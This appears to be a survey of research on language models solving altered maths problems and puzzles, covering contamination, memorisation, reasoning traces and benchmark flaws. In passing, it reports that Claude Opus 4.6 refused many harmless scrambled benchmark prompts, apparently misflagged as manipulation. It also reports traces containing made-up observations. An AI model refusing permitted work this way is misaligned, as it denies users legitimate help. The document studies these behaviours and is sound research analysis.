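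*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) contains problems from the Putnam competition for university students, along with variations of 100 of them. One original problem is to count the points in a grid that can't be the end of a certain kind of spiral. For coordinates from 0 to N, the answer is 5N − 2, so changing N from 2011 to 4680 changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398. A solver who has found the general argument only has to redo the arithmetic.

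o1-preview scored 51% on the originals and 43% on the variations, GPT-4o 30% and 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28% and 27%. (The abstract gives a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, which doesn't match these scores.) However, only 37 of the 100 variations have new numbers. The other 63 rename the variables and rephrase the text, so the original answer is still right. A model that recited the answer would pass, and a drop on those problems would have to come from the rewording.

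In programming, changing the input values can still lower a more recent model's score. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict what 684 short programs will do, with the benchmark's own input and with ten altered inputs for each program. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 19.5 points lower on the altered ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 35% on the original inputs and lost less than two points. Memorisation may explain GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the original inputs. But the altered inputs may also be harder, because they sometimes make a program crash and the model must then predict the error.

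### A new method needed

For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American secondary-school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write a simple and a hard variant of each. The original method still solves the simple variant, but the hard one needs a new method. Both variants had to have a different answer from the original. For the simple ones, the students mostly changed numbers. For the hard ones, they raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry that the original solution relied on, or made a number so large that trying every case was impractical. Huang and colleagues did not let the models use tools, because a short search program could solve many of the problems.

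| Model | Long reasoning | Originals (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | yes | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | yes | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | no | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The three reasoning models lost almost nothing on the simple variants and 14 to 16 points on the hard ones. The other three lost about five points on the simple variants and 21 to 28 on the hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 11 points higher than plain Gemini 2.0 Flash on the hard variants, although it had done worse than that model on the trivialised puzzles of Malek and colleagues. Long reasoning seems to help when a change makes a problem harder, even if it didn't help Flash Thinking notice when a change had made a problem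 easy.

The simple variants show that the editing itself didn't cause the reasoning models' drop. To estimate how much of the drop comes from harder mathematics, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard variant but had solved the original or the simple one, and compared its solutions. In a sample of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The rest were ordinary failures such as miscalculations, missed cases and gaps in knowledge. With a sample that small, the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and the difference between the two models may be due to chance.

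Some errors are hard to blame on difficulty. One original problem asks for all integers n such that ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, and the only answer is 5. The hard variant asks for the smallest integer n such that ⌊n²/9⌋ − ⌊n/3⌋² = 2. o1-mini did the harder part, correctly finding 10 and 13, but then gave both as its answer, as if the question still asked for all solutions. It gave the correct answer, 10, in 15 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in the other five.

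The round-table problem, which the paper uses to illustrate memorisation, is a less clear example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard variant in 10 of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its errors came from reducing the new condition to the old one.

Copying the original answer was also fairly rare. For most models, less than 10% of the errors on the hard variants were final answers that matched the original problem's. The exceptions were o1-mini and the two Gemini 2.0 Flash models, which made fewer ordinary mistakes. When Huang and colleagues read the matching responses, they found almost no word-for-word repetition of the original solution.

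Huang and colleagues also tested the models with the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model with the simple variants. On the hard variants it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also turned many right answers wrong, and for most models the net gain was under 5%. Huang and colleagues attribute the new errors to the misleading example. Some would have occurred anyway, since a model that solves a problem in half its attempts will often get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next by chance.

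All three reasoning models in the table are about two years old, so the size of their drop in score is a poor guide to how current models would do. In newer results, leading models lose little or nothing, but most of those results are for changes in wording.

### Same answer, different text

When a variant keeps the original answer, a model that repeats the familiar answer is still correct, so a drop in accuracy means that the new text interfered. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) contains 130 competition problems and four rewordings of each. GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the rewordings, a difference equal to one problem in 130. By late 2025, then, a frontier model lost almost no accuracy when competition problems were simply reworded. Small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output lost more. The version with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) fell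 from 58.4% to 48.9%, and the one with seven billion fell from 73.1% to 67.1%. A 70-billion-parameter version lost only 1.5 points.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 much stranger transformations to the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Some alter the wording, for example by inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers or by swapping words for their opposites and listing the swaps in the prompt. Others reverse the order of the words or letters, mix two problems together word by word or letter by letter, or wind the text back and forth across a grid. A program can undo each transformation. The prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the problem before solving it, except for the double negations, which need no explanation.

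GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged them as attempts at manipulation. The losses were largest among open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47%.

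Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting, but the pattern of failures suggests a narrower problem. The models handled changes of vocabulary fairly well and did worst when they had to work with individual letters, which is difficult for any system that processes text in tokens of several letters each. On AIME 2024, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 99% to 65% between the same two layouts. A wrong final answer could mean either that the model failed to restore the problem or that it restored the problem and then failed to solve it.

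The length limit also makes the scores harder to interpret. An attempt that reached 32,000 tokens counted as wrong, and Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems laid out around the edge of a rectangle, where it averaged 27,000 tokens. Many of those attempts probably hit the limit. Few users write in ciphers, so the benchmark is also a weak guide to everyday use. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) makes a similar point when it contrasts these transformations with naturalistic variation.

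Typing errors are a more natural change, and they still affect frontier models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 88% to 77% in standard mode. In thinking mode, GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on clean text, but the slips lowered its accuracy by an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the frontier systems compared. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption, though with 100 questions per task, the comparison between modes is fairly rough. Accuracy fell most on GSM8K, perhaps because a slip that hits a number can change the problem itself.

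These results are compatible with GPT-5.4's 3% loss on scrambled AIME problems. Golikov and colleagues' transformations lose no information and come with instructions for undoing them, so a model can recover the exact problem by following them step by step. With a typing error, the model isn't told that the text has changed, and the problem may have more than one plausible reading.

Other tests add an irrelevant sentence, like the remark about cats. The problem about two approaching cars, for example, might mention that one of them travelled 40 km the day before. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that inserting a clause or changing values in GSM-Symbolic problems cut accuracy by more than 60% in some cases. The survey doesn't separate the two changes, but the weak effect of new numbers in the later re-test suggests that the inserted clauses caused most of the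 drop. Such a drop is evidence that the models were distracted, not that they had memorised the problems. These results come from 2024 models.

Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt, asked for solutions to all of them, and scored only the last. All the open-weight reasoning models, from seven to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The commercial models, which they tested with one problem and with four, were less affected.

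They call this "intra-query attention dilution" and blame the text of the earlier solutions. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. While the models they examined worked on the last problem, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because some attention to a long stretch of earlier text may be harmless. If the explanation is right, a model's earlier reasoning could also interfere with its later steps on a single problem.

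### Test problems in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the problems later used to test it. It can happen by accident, because developers gather text from across the web.

Gulati and colleagues gave a model extra training to simulate contamination. Before this training, the model solved 23% of the 100 original Putnam problems and 12% of the variations. Afterwards, it solved 80% of the originals and 33% of the variations, so the gap grew from 11 percentage points to 47. The score on the variations also rose, possibly because most of them keep the original answer, so a variant benchmark of this kind doesn't completely remove the effect of contamination.

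MATH-Perturb includes what looks like a naturally occurring case of memorization. The MATH collection is split into training and test problems. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, scored 32% on original training problems but only 7% on their simple variants. It scored 5% on original test problems and 8% on their variants. Nearly all of its apparent ability was limited to the original training problems, which developers are free to train on. The reasoning models showed no comparable pattern.

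Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving a model the first 60% of each problem and checking whether it completed the rest word for word, a kind of test that Fascendini and colleagues used on riddles. A model could not deduce the missing words through mathematical skill. Yet given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7.

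| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed exactly (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, completed exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It could not complete any of the problems in the two newest sets. This is strong evidence that the older sets were in Qwen's training data. It also fits the model's lower scores on problems with new numbers. In VAR-MATH, the model averaged 36.9% on the original AMC 2023 problems and 22.7% on the new versions.

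Contamination matters for reasoning models because researchers have used these benchmarks to measure what reinforcement learning adds. Some reported that Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500, where both rewards decided by a coin toss and rewards for matching a popular wrong answer noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse with the same rewards.

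Qwen's base model hadn't learned the standard chat format and did much worse when its prompt used it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the format, and so didn't reflect better mathematics.

Wu and colleagues propose that the rest comes from the training method, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards move it between them with no overall direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the upper limit never applies and even random rewards tend to make the token more likely. Random rewards thus strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which on a contaminated benchmark is often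 the memorised answer.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions of five and ten steps. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

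This comparison doesn't quite rule out the rival explanation that Qwen is simply better at mathematics and so benefits from any training, although the paper concludes that it does. Long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Their answers are long decimals, the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses, and the untrained model was much less confident about them. Under the proposed mechanism, confidence allows random rewards to work, and a model can also be confident about easy problems it has never seen. New competition problems on which Qwen was already confident would have separated the two explanations better.

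The case against random rewards is still strong, and it casts doubt on gains measured only with Qwen2.5 on the older benchmarks. Accurate rewards did improve the model on problems it couldn't have memorised, so the case doesn't extend to all reinforcement learning.

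## What the written reasoning does with the changed condition

A model that gets an altered puzzle wrong may have missed the change, or it may have noticed the change and then reasoned its way back to the original puzzle. A right answer can also rest on reasoning meant for the original puzzle. The obvious way to tell these cases apart is to read the model's written reasoning, but companies often withhold it, and the answer doesn't always depend on it.

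### Four outcomes

Some solutions never mention the change. In one puzzle, a man in the dark has 53 socks in three colours and wants to be certain of getting a black pair. In the trivialised version by Malek and colleagues, he only needs one sock for each foot, and left and right socks are the same, so two are enough. o1 answered four, the number that guarantees two socks of the same colour. The altered question doesn't ask for matching socks, and o1 didn't mention the difference. Its answer about Linda also leaves out the added sentence about the feminist movement.

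A model can also state the change and use it. In a famous puzzle, each pair of rabbits matures and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). In the version in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the rabbits are "permanently infertile". A model without long reasoning correctly concluded that there would be no births and the population would stay constant.

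A reasoning model mentioned the same phrase but called its literal meaning trivial, interpreted the rabbits as "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. o1 similarly reinterpreted a puzzle from Malek and colleagues in which two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left. The correct answer is five ducks, but the original puzzle has a duck in place of the chicken and its answer is three. o1 justified the original answer of three by proposing that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

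A model can explain a condition away with less invention than this. In another of their puzzles, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg and must cross a river in a boat that carries 300 kg. The boat in the original puzzle carries only 100 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and noted that the total was within the limit, but in the same sentence it wrote that they couldn't all go at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg. It planned five crossings when one was enough.

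Finally, a model can reach the right answer with reasoning borrowed from the original puzzle, as o1 did when it decided from remainders alone that the chameleons could all turn maroon. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues checked 50 solutions to altered puzzles, sentence by sentence, for lucky steps, which go from a flawed premise to a correct conclusion. The solutions came from five small open models without long reasoning. Fewer than 6% of the steps were lucky, while roughly 25% to 35% reached a wrong conclusion. The share of lucky steps doesn't show how many right answers depended on luck, since a single lucky step may be enough to make a solution come out right.

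The o1 examples come from the solutions it gave to the user, not from its reasoning traces, which may have addressed the sentence about Linda. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), OpenAI has not published the raw traces of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Studies of complete traces therefore depend mostly on open-weight models.

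### ReasoningTrap: the problems

Jang and colleagues studied how often a model recognizes a condition but fails to follow it. Their dataset, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles.

GPT-4o mini proposed five altered versions of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. OpenAI's o4-mini solved and checked these 1,100 proposals, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed those that remained. Only 34 AIME variants and 50 MATH variants passed both checks. In one of the paper's examples, z is a positive real number, but reasoning models treated it as a complex number of absolute value 4.

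The 80 puzzles are trivialised versions of only ten puzzle ideas. One idea comes from a thought experiment in which a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can still take a new guest if every guest moves up one room. In the altered version, an infinite car park is only partly full, so the new car can take any empty space. In another puzzle, the model reads that one of 12 coins is rumoured to be heavier, but that all the coins are identical, and must say which is heavier. If a change left several plausible answers, Jang and colleagues added an instruction, such as to find the simplest valid solution. A model that mishandles one idea can fail several puzzles at once, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 80 unrelated puzzles.

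The mathematics has a more serious problem. The paper prints six of the altered problems with their solutions, and three of the six answers are wrong:

- One problem asks for every real x for which (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The answer given is 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the least possible value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1. The answer given sets b equal to 1.
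- A third assigns the digits 1 to 9 to nine letters, requires a to f to be consecutive numbers, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The answer given is 1/36. But (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) is 6/504, or 1/84.

If these samples are typical, a model that solves the problems correctly will often get no credit. Marking also required an exact match with the reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer written in another form. The puzzle results are better evidence, since most of the answers are obvious and a language model judged whether each response matched the key in meaning. Even there, the key for one puzzle gives 1 as the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is known, but 0 is also defensible.

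### ReasoningTrap: the measures

The basic score is pass@1, the share of attempts that end in the correct answer. Each model made 16 attempts at every question in the main experiments.

To separate misreading from later failure, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the question, the reference solution and the first 15 paragraphs of the model's output. They asked it whether any part of that output resembled any step of the reference solution. The share of attempts that pass this check is the perception score. They then calculated accuracy among the passing attempts alone:

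p-pass@1 = (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + c_N p_N) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

N is the number of attempts. For attempt k, pₖ is 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, and cₖ is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If ten of 16 attempts pass and four of those ten are correct, p-pass@1 is 4/10, or 40%, regardless of the other six. If no attempt passes, the score is defined as zero.

A model can pass the "perception" check without understanding the changed condition. The reference solution to the car park puzzle begins by pointing out that the garage is only partly full, so a model can pass by repeating that condition. The paper's claim that models override conditions they fully understand is therefore stronger than this check can support. A safer reading is that the model had written the condition, or something close to it, before it went wrong.

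### Failing after taking in the condition

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, shows the effect most clearly. On the puzzles, turning on thinking mode raised its perception score from 84.2% to 96.3% but lowered its pass@1 from 67.7% to 37.2%.

Multiplying the perception score by p-pass@1 gives the share of all attempts that passed the check and reached the right answer. This is about 63% with thinking off (0.842 × 0.743) and about 37% with thinking on (0.963 × 0.383). The share that passed the check but got the wrong answer rose from about 22% with thinking off to about 59% with thinking on, while the share that failed the check and got the wrong answer fell from about 11% to about 3%. These figures are approximate because the published scores may be averages over questions. By the check's measure, the extra failures with thinking on came after the model had taken in the conditions.

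The check may account for part of the contrast. With thinking off, responses are short, so the first 15 paragraphs may include the final answer. A wrong answer is less likely to resemble the reference solution, so the judge may record a later mistake as a failure to perceive the conditions, which would raise p-pass@1 for the short responses. But even if every failed attempt with thinking off had perceived the conditions, the share that perceived them and failed would be only 32%, about half the figure with thinking on. The drop in pass@1 doesn't depend on the check.

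The table gives the puzzle results for all the pairs, with the last column calculated in the same way.

| Model | Long reasoning | Perception score (%) | p-pass@1 (%) | pass@1 (%) | Passed the check but failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | off | 84.2 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 96.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 86.2 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 97.4 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 60 |
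| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 89.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 79.7 | 65.9 | 52.8 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94.1 | 70.1 | 65.9 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 94.1 | 69.4 | 65.6 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 80.0 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 97.3 | 51.7 | 50.6 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no | 73.0 | 40.9 | 30.2 | 43 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 97.7 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 59 |
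| ChatGPT-4o | no | 89.1 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 32 |
| o3-mini | yes | 62.5 | 59.3 | 39.2 | 25 |
| o4-mini | yes | 39.8 | 56.4 | 29.5 | 17 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models mostly do worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. This is true on p-pass@1, their preferred measure, but the pass@1 results are more mixed. Both Qwen3 models scored more than 26 points lower with thinking on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same in both modes. DeepSeek-R1 scored three points below V3, within the margin of about four points that the paper gives for each score.

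QwQ-32B scored eight points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart in the paper. The two models were about equally accurate on attempts that passed the check, so QwQ-32B's gain came from passing more often. This advantage disappears if p-pass@1 is the only measure, because that score gives no credit for noticing a condition that another model misses.

Qwen3-32B also did worse on the mathematics problems with thinking on. On the AIME variants, its pass@1 fell from 43.4% to 29.6% and its perception score from 90.8% to 76.8%. In both modes, about half of all attempts passed the perception check but still failed. Taken at face value, the loss came from missing the conditions more often, not from failing more often after reading them. But 15 paragraphs may have been too few for a long mathematical trace to reach anything resembling the reference solution. The evidence that thinking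 mode causes failures after the model has read the conditions therefore comes only from the puzzles.

The low perception scores of o3-mini and o4-mini are more likely due to hidden traces than to poor reading, since the judge can only have worked from the final response or a summary. About 56% of o4-mini's puzzle attempts that passed the check were right, compared with roughly 12% of those that didn't. For GPT-4o, which has no hidden trace, the gap is even wider, at 64% to about 1%. Passing the check is therefore close to getting the answer right when the response is short, and o4-mini's perception score of 39.8% is weak evidence of how well it read the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash's identical perception scores in its two modes may have a similar cause, if the judge saw only its final answers in both.

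Hidden traces can't explain o4-mini's low accuracy, since grading a final answer doesn't require the trace. Its mathematics scores match those the paper's appendix lists for its low reasoning setting. If the puzzle scores come from the same setting, they may understate what the model could do.

### Between the condition and the answer

Jang and colleagues describe three ways a reasoning trace reverts to the original puzzle. They give examples but do not count how often each occurs.

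In "interpretation overload", the model keeps adding alternatives to a straightforward reading instead of accepting it. It may switch between readings partway through and contradict itself. The infertile rabbits puzzle shows how this can lead the model back to the original puzzle. Once the model treats "permanently" as open to interpretation, the Fibonacci sequence becomes a possible answer, and it is the one that makes the puzzle look worth asking.

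In "input distrust", the model treats the text as containing an error, such as a typo or mistranslation. One altered puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, which was meant to rule out the familiar solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. A reasoning model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

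In "partial instruction attention", the model follows some conditions and neglects others, usually favouring the later or more noticeable ones. Unlike the other two patterns, this one needn't include an argument against the neglected condition, so it can be hard to tell whether the model registered the condition at all.

To follow the drift numerically, Jang and colleagues calculated a contamination ratio. They split each trace into paragraphs and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then compared every paragraph with the original solution and with the altered one:

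S = (1/p) × Σ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_orig) > cos(rᵢ, r_mod)]

Here p is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is the list of numbers for paragraph i, and r_orig and r_mod are the lists for the two solutions. The cosine (cos) is higher when two lists are more alike. The bracket is 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original solution and 0 otherwise. If six of a trace's ten paragraphs are closer to the original, the ratio is 0.6.

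Accuracy among attempts that passed the perception check hardly changed until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, contamination increased as the reasoning went on. Models without long reasoning showed no such consistent pattern.

The ratio measures resemblance to the original solution, not reliance on it. A paragraph that describes the usual Fibonacci argument to reject it may count as contaminated, and a paragraph only marginally closer to the original counts as much as one that copies it. Length may also matter, because the reference solution to a trivialised puzzle is often three short sentences, and any elaborate paragraph may look more like the original's longer solution. Some of the rise in contamination towards a wrong answer is to be expected, since a model about to give the familiar answer will usually have just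 written out the familiar solution. The ratio does show that many traces don't begin by reciting the original solution and only later become more like it.

### Noticing the change in newer studies

Newer models sometimes act on the change. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, the grading model also classed each one-sentence explanation as inventive if it relied on a trick or a non-literal reading, and as literal if it took the text at face value. The tested models gave inventive explanations for 82.7% of the original riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, which have no trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had high accuracy, switched to literal explanations for the large majority of the altered riddles. Every other model still gave inventive explanations for more than a third of them.

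The models gave inventive explanations for 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles. Most of these errors therefore came from trying to solve a riddle that the alteration had removed, rather than from mistakes in simple reasoning such as counting days. But a one-sentence explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, and it can't show whether the model noticed the change and then dismissed it.

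*TuringSpace* (November 2026) follows complete traces on interactive CAPTCHAs, the small tasks that websites use to tell people from programs. These are not altered versions of famous puzzles. In one analysis, open-weight reasoning models that had formed a wrong belief about a puzzle questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but had given it up by the end in only 7.5%. They switched to the correct belief in 6.5%, almost always only after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

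Some of these models had already found the solution. In one puzzle the task was to predict where a falling block would land. A model correctly concluded which cell it would land in, but then submitted its first choice, citing uncertainty about how far the block would fall. In 36 attempts a model worked out the correct solution and rejected it. Its reasoning included a made-up observation in 86% of these attempts and a made-up past experience in 89%. The mistake here came from the model's own first guess, whereas with the rabbits it came from a famous puzzle. In both cases the model discarded a correct reading that was in its trace, so a trace can contain the right idea, or doubt about the wrong one, and still end in a wrong answer.

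### Whether the answer depends on the trace

The model may have reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" to fit a Fibonacci answer it was already going to give, rather than giving that answer because of the reinterpretation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of what a model does.

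Quanta Magazine reports that the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suggests that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making the model more likely to retrieve something useful. If so, a trace could cause errors on altered puzzles even if it doesn't accurately record the model's reasoning, because each line about breeding rabbits, for example, would make another such line more likely.

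Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its solution and deleted everything after it. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model without long reasoning, then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

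The last figure is probably too high. In a random sample from the harder tasks, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Much of the difference came from mistakes in scoring answers that were words or option letters. Comparing only arithmetic tasks avoids that problem, because a program can match the numbers. Changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the grade-school problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Gemma evidently needed to rely on the step it had written for the hard problems but not for the easy ones.

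Jia and Mu also tested a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and it carried errors through less often, in 3% to 17% of cases. But they edited the solution it writes after its trace, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle an error in the trace itself.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. At each point they inserted a false fact, a wrong step, random text or some other disturbance, and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight were right, and most models nearly always recovered. One problem involved a two-digit number that becomes a three-digit number when a 5 is put in front of it. When the researchers inserted a false rule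 about multiplying by nine, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to what the problem said.

Altered puzzles require this behaviour, but the experiment made it easier by using only problems that all the models had already solved, many of them published competition problems. If a model partly remembered a solution, that memory would help it recover from the inserted error. With an altered puzzle, remembering the original makes the error more likely, and going back to the problem helps only if the model then accepts the condition as written.

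Expressions of doubt seem to have helped models recover. They appeared in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces and became more common straight after an interruption. When another model paraphrased the trace and removed much of the hedging, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. Doubt may help a model catch a mistake in its own last step, but on altered puzzles it could also lead the model to question the user's condition and abandon the right answer, as with the Tower of Hanoi.

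In other tests, answers depend heavily on the written steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts about nonsense words, so that it had to look up each link in the prompt. When they replaced a written step with a different word, the final answer changed to match in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at that step (the numbers it computes while processing the text) with those from a run with the other word. The answer changed to match in 76.9% of cases. Editing the text therefore gave a somewhat higher estimate of dependence than replacing the activations, perhaps because the model can reread an edited word and adjust to it.

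The contrast between 88% here and 4% for Gemma on easy mathematics would make sense if a model relies on its written steps mainly when it has no other way to reach the answer. A model can't recall the answer to a chain of nonsense words, but it can recall the familiar answer to a famous puzzle without reasoning, so the steps that appear to lead to that answer may have had little influence. This is an inference from different tasks and small models, and there is also evidence that text inside a trace can have a large effect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, and an element that had appeared in over 99% of their answers became 73 to 92 percentage points less common.

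Editing experiments can overstate or understate how much a model depends on its reasoning. In a test described in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), corrupting the final step, which stated the answer, cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the reasoning step just before it made no difference. An edit can therefore appear to show that a model depends on its reasoning when the model is only copying a stated answer. An edit can also miss real dependence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) points out that traces are repetitive and that a model can make up for one damaged step by using others.

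None of these experiments used altered puzzles, but the rabbit trace suggests a simple experiment that would. A researcher could change "temporarily infertile" back to "permanently infertile" wherever it appears in the trace, delete everything after the last change, and let the model continue. If the model still produced the Fibonacci sequence, its reinterpretation of the phrase probably did not cause the error.

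## Presuming a misprint, presuming a solution

Giving the familiar answer to an altered puzzle is sometimes defensible, because people mistype well-known puzzles and a helpful reader may answer the question the writer probably meant. If someone asks how many hours pass before two cars meet but describes them driving apart, the mismatch suggests a mistake. On this view, some errors on altered puzzles come from sensible guesses about what the user meant, and the tests penalise a habit that is useful in ordinary conversation.

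### When repairing the text is the better guess

The defence depends on how common slips are compared with deliberate changes. Take some invented numbers. Of 10,000 people who send a model some version of the car puzzle, 9,990 mean the original and ten mean the version in which the cars drive apart. One in 500 of those who mean the original makes a slip that turns it into the other version. The model then receives the altered text from about 30 people: 20 who slipped and ten who meant it. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how common it is and how often it would produce the text:

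P(slip | altered text) = (9,990 × 1/500) / (9,990 × 1/500 + 10) ≈ 20/30

The familiar answer is therefore what the user wants about two times in three. If only one person in 5,000 slips, there are two slips and ten deliberate changes. The probability then falls to 2/12, or about 17%, and the literal answer is the better guess. The two answers are equally likely to be what the user wants when about one person in 1,000 slips.

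A statement that the text is correct should lower the probability that it contains a slip. Suppose half of the ten people who meant the altered version add such a statement, and so does one in 20 of those who slipped, because they didn't reread what they had typed. That leaves five people who meant the text and one who slipped, so the probability of a slip drops from two in three to one in six. At these rates, the familiar answer is still the better guess only if slips originally outnumbered deliberate changes by more than ten to one.

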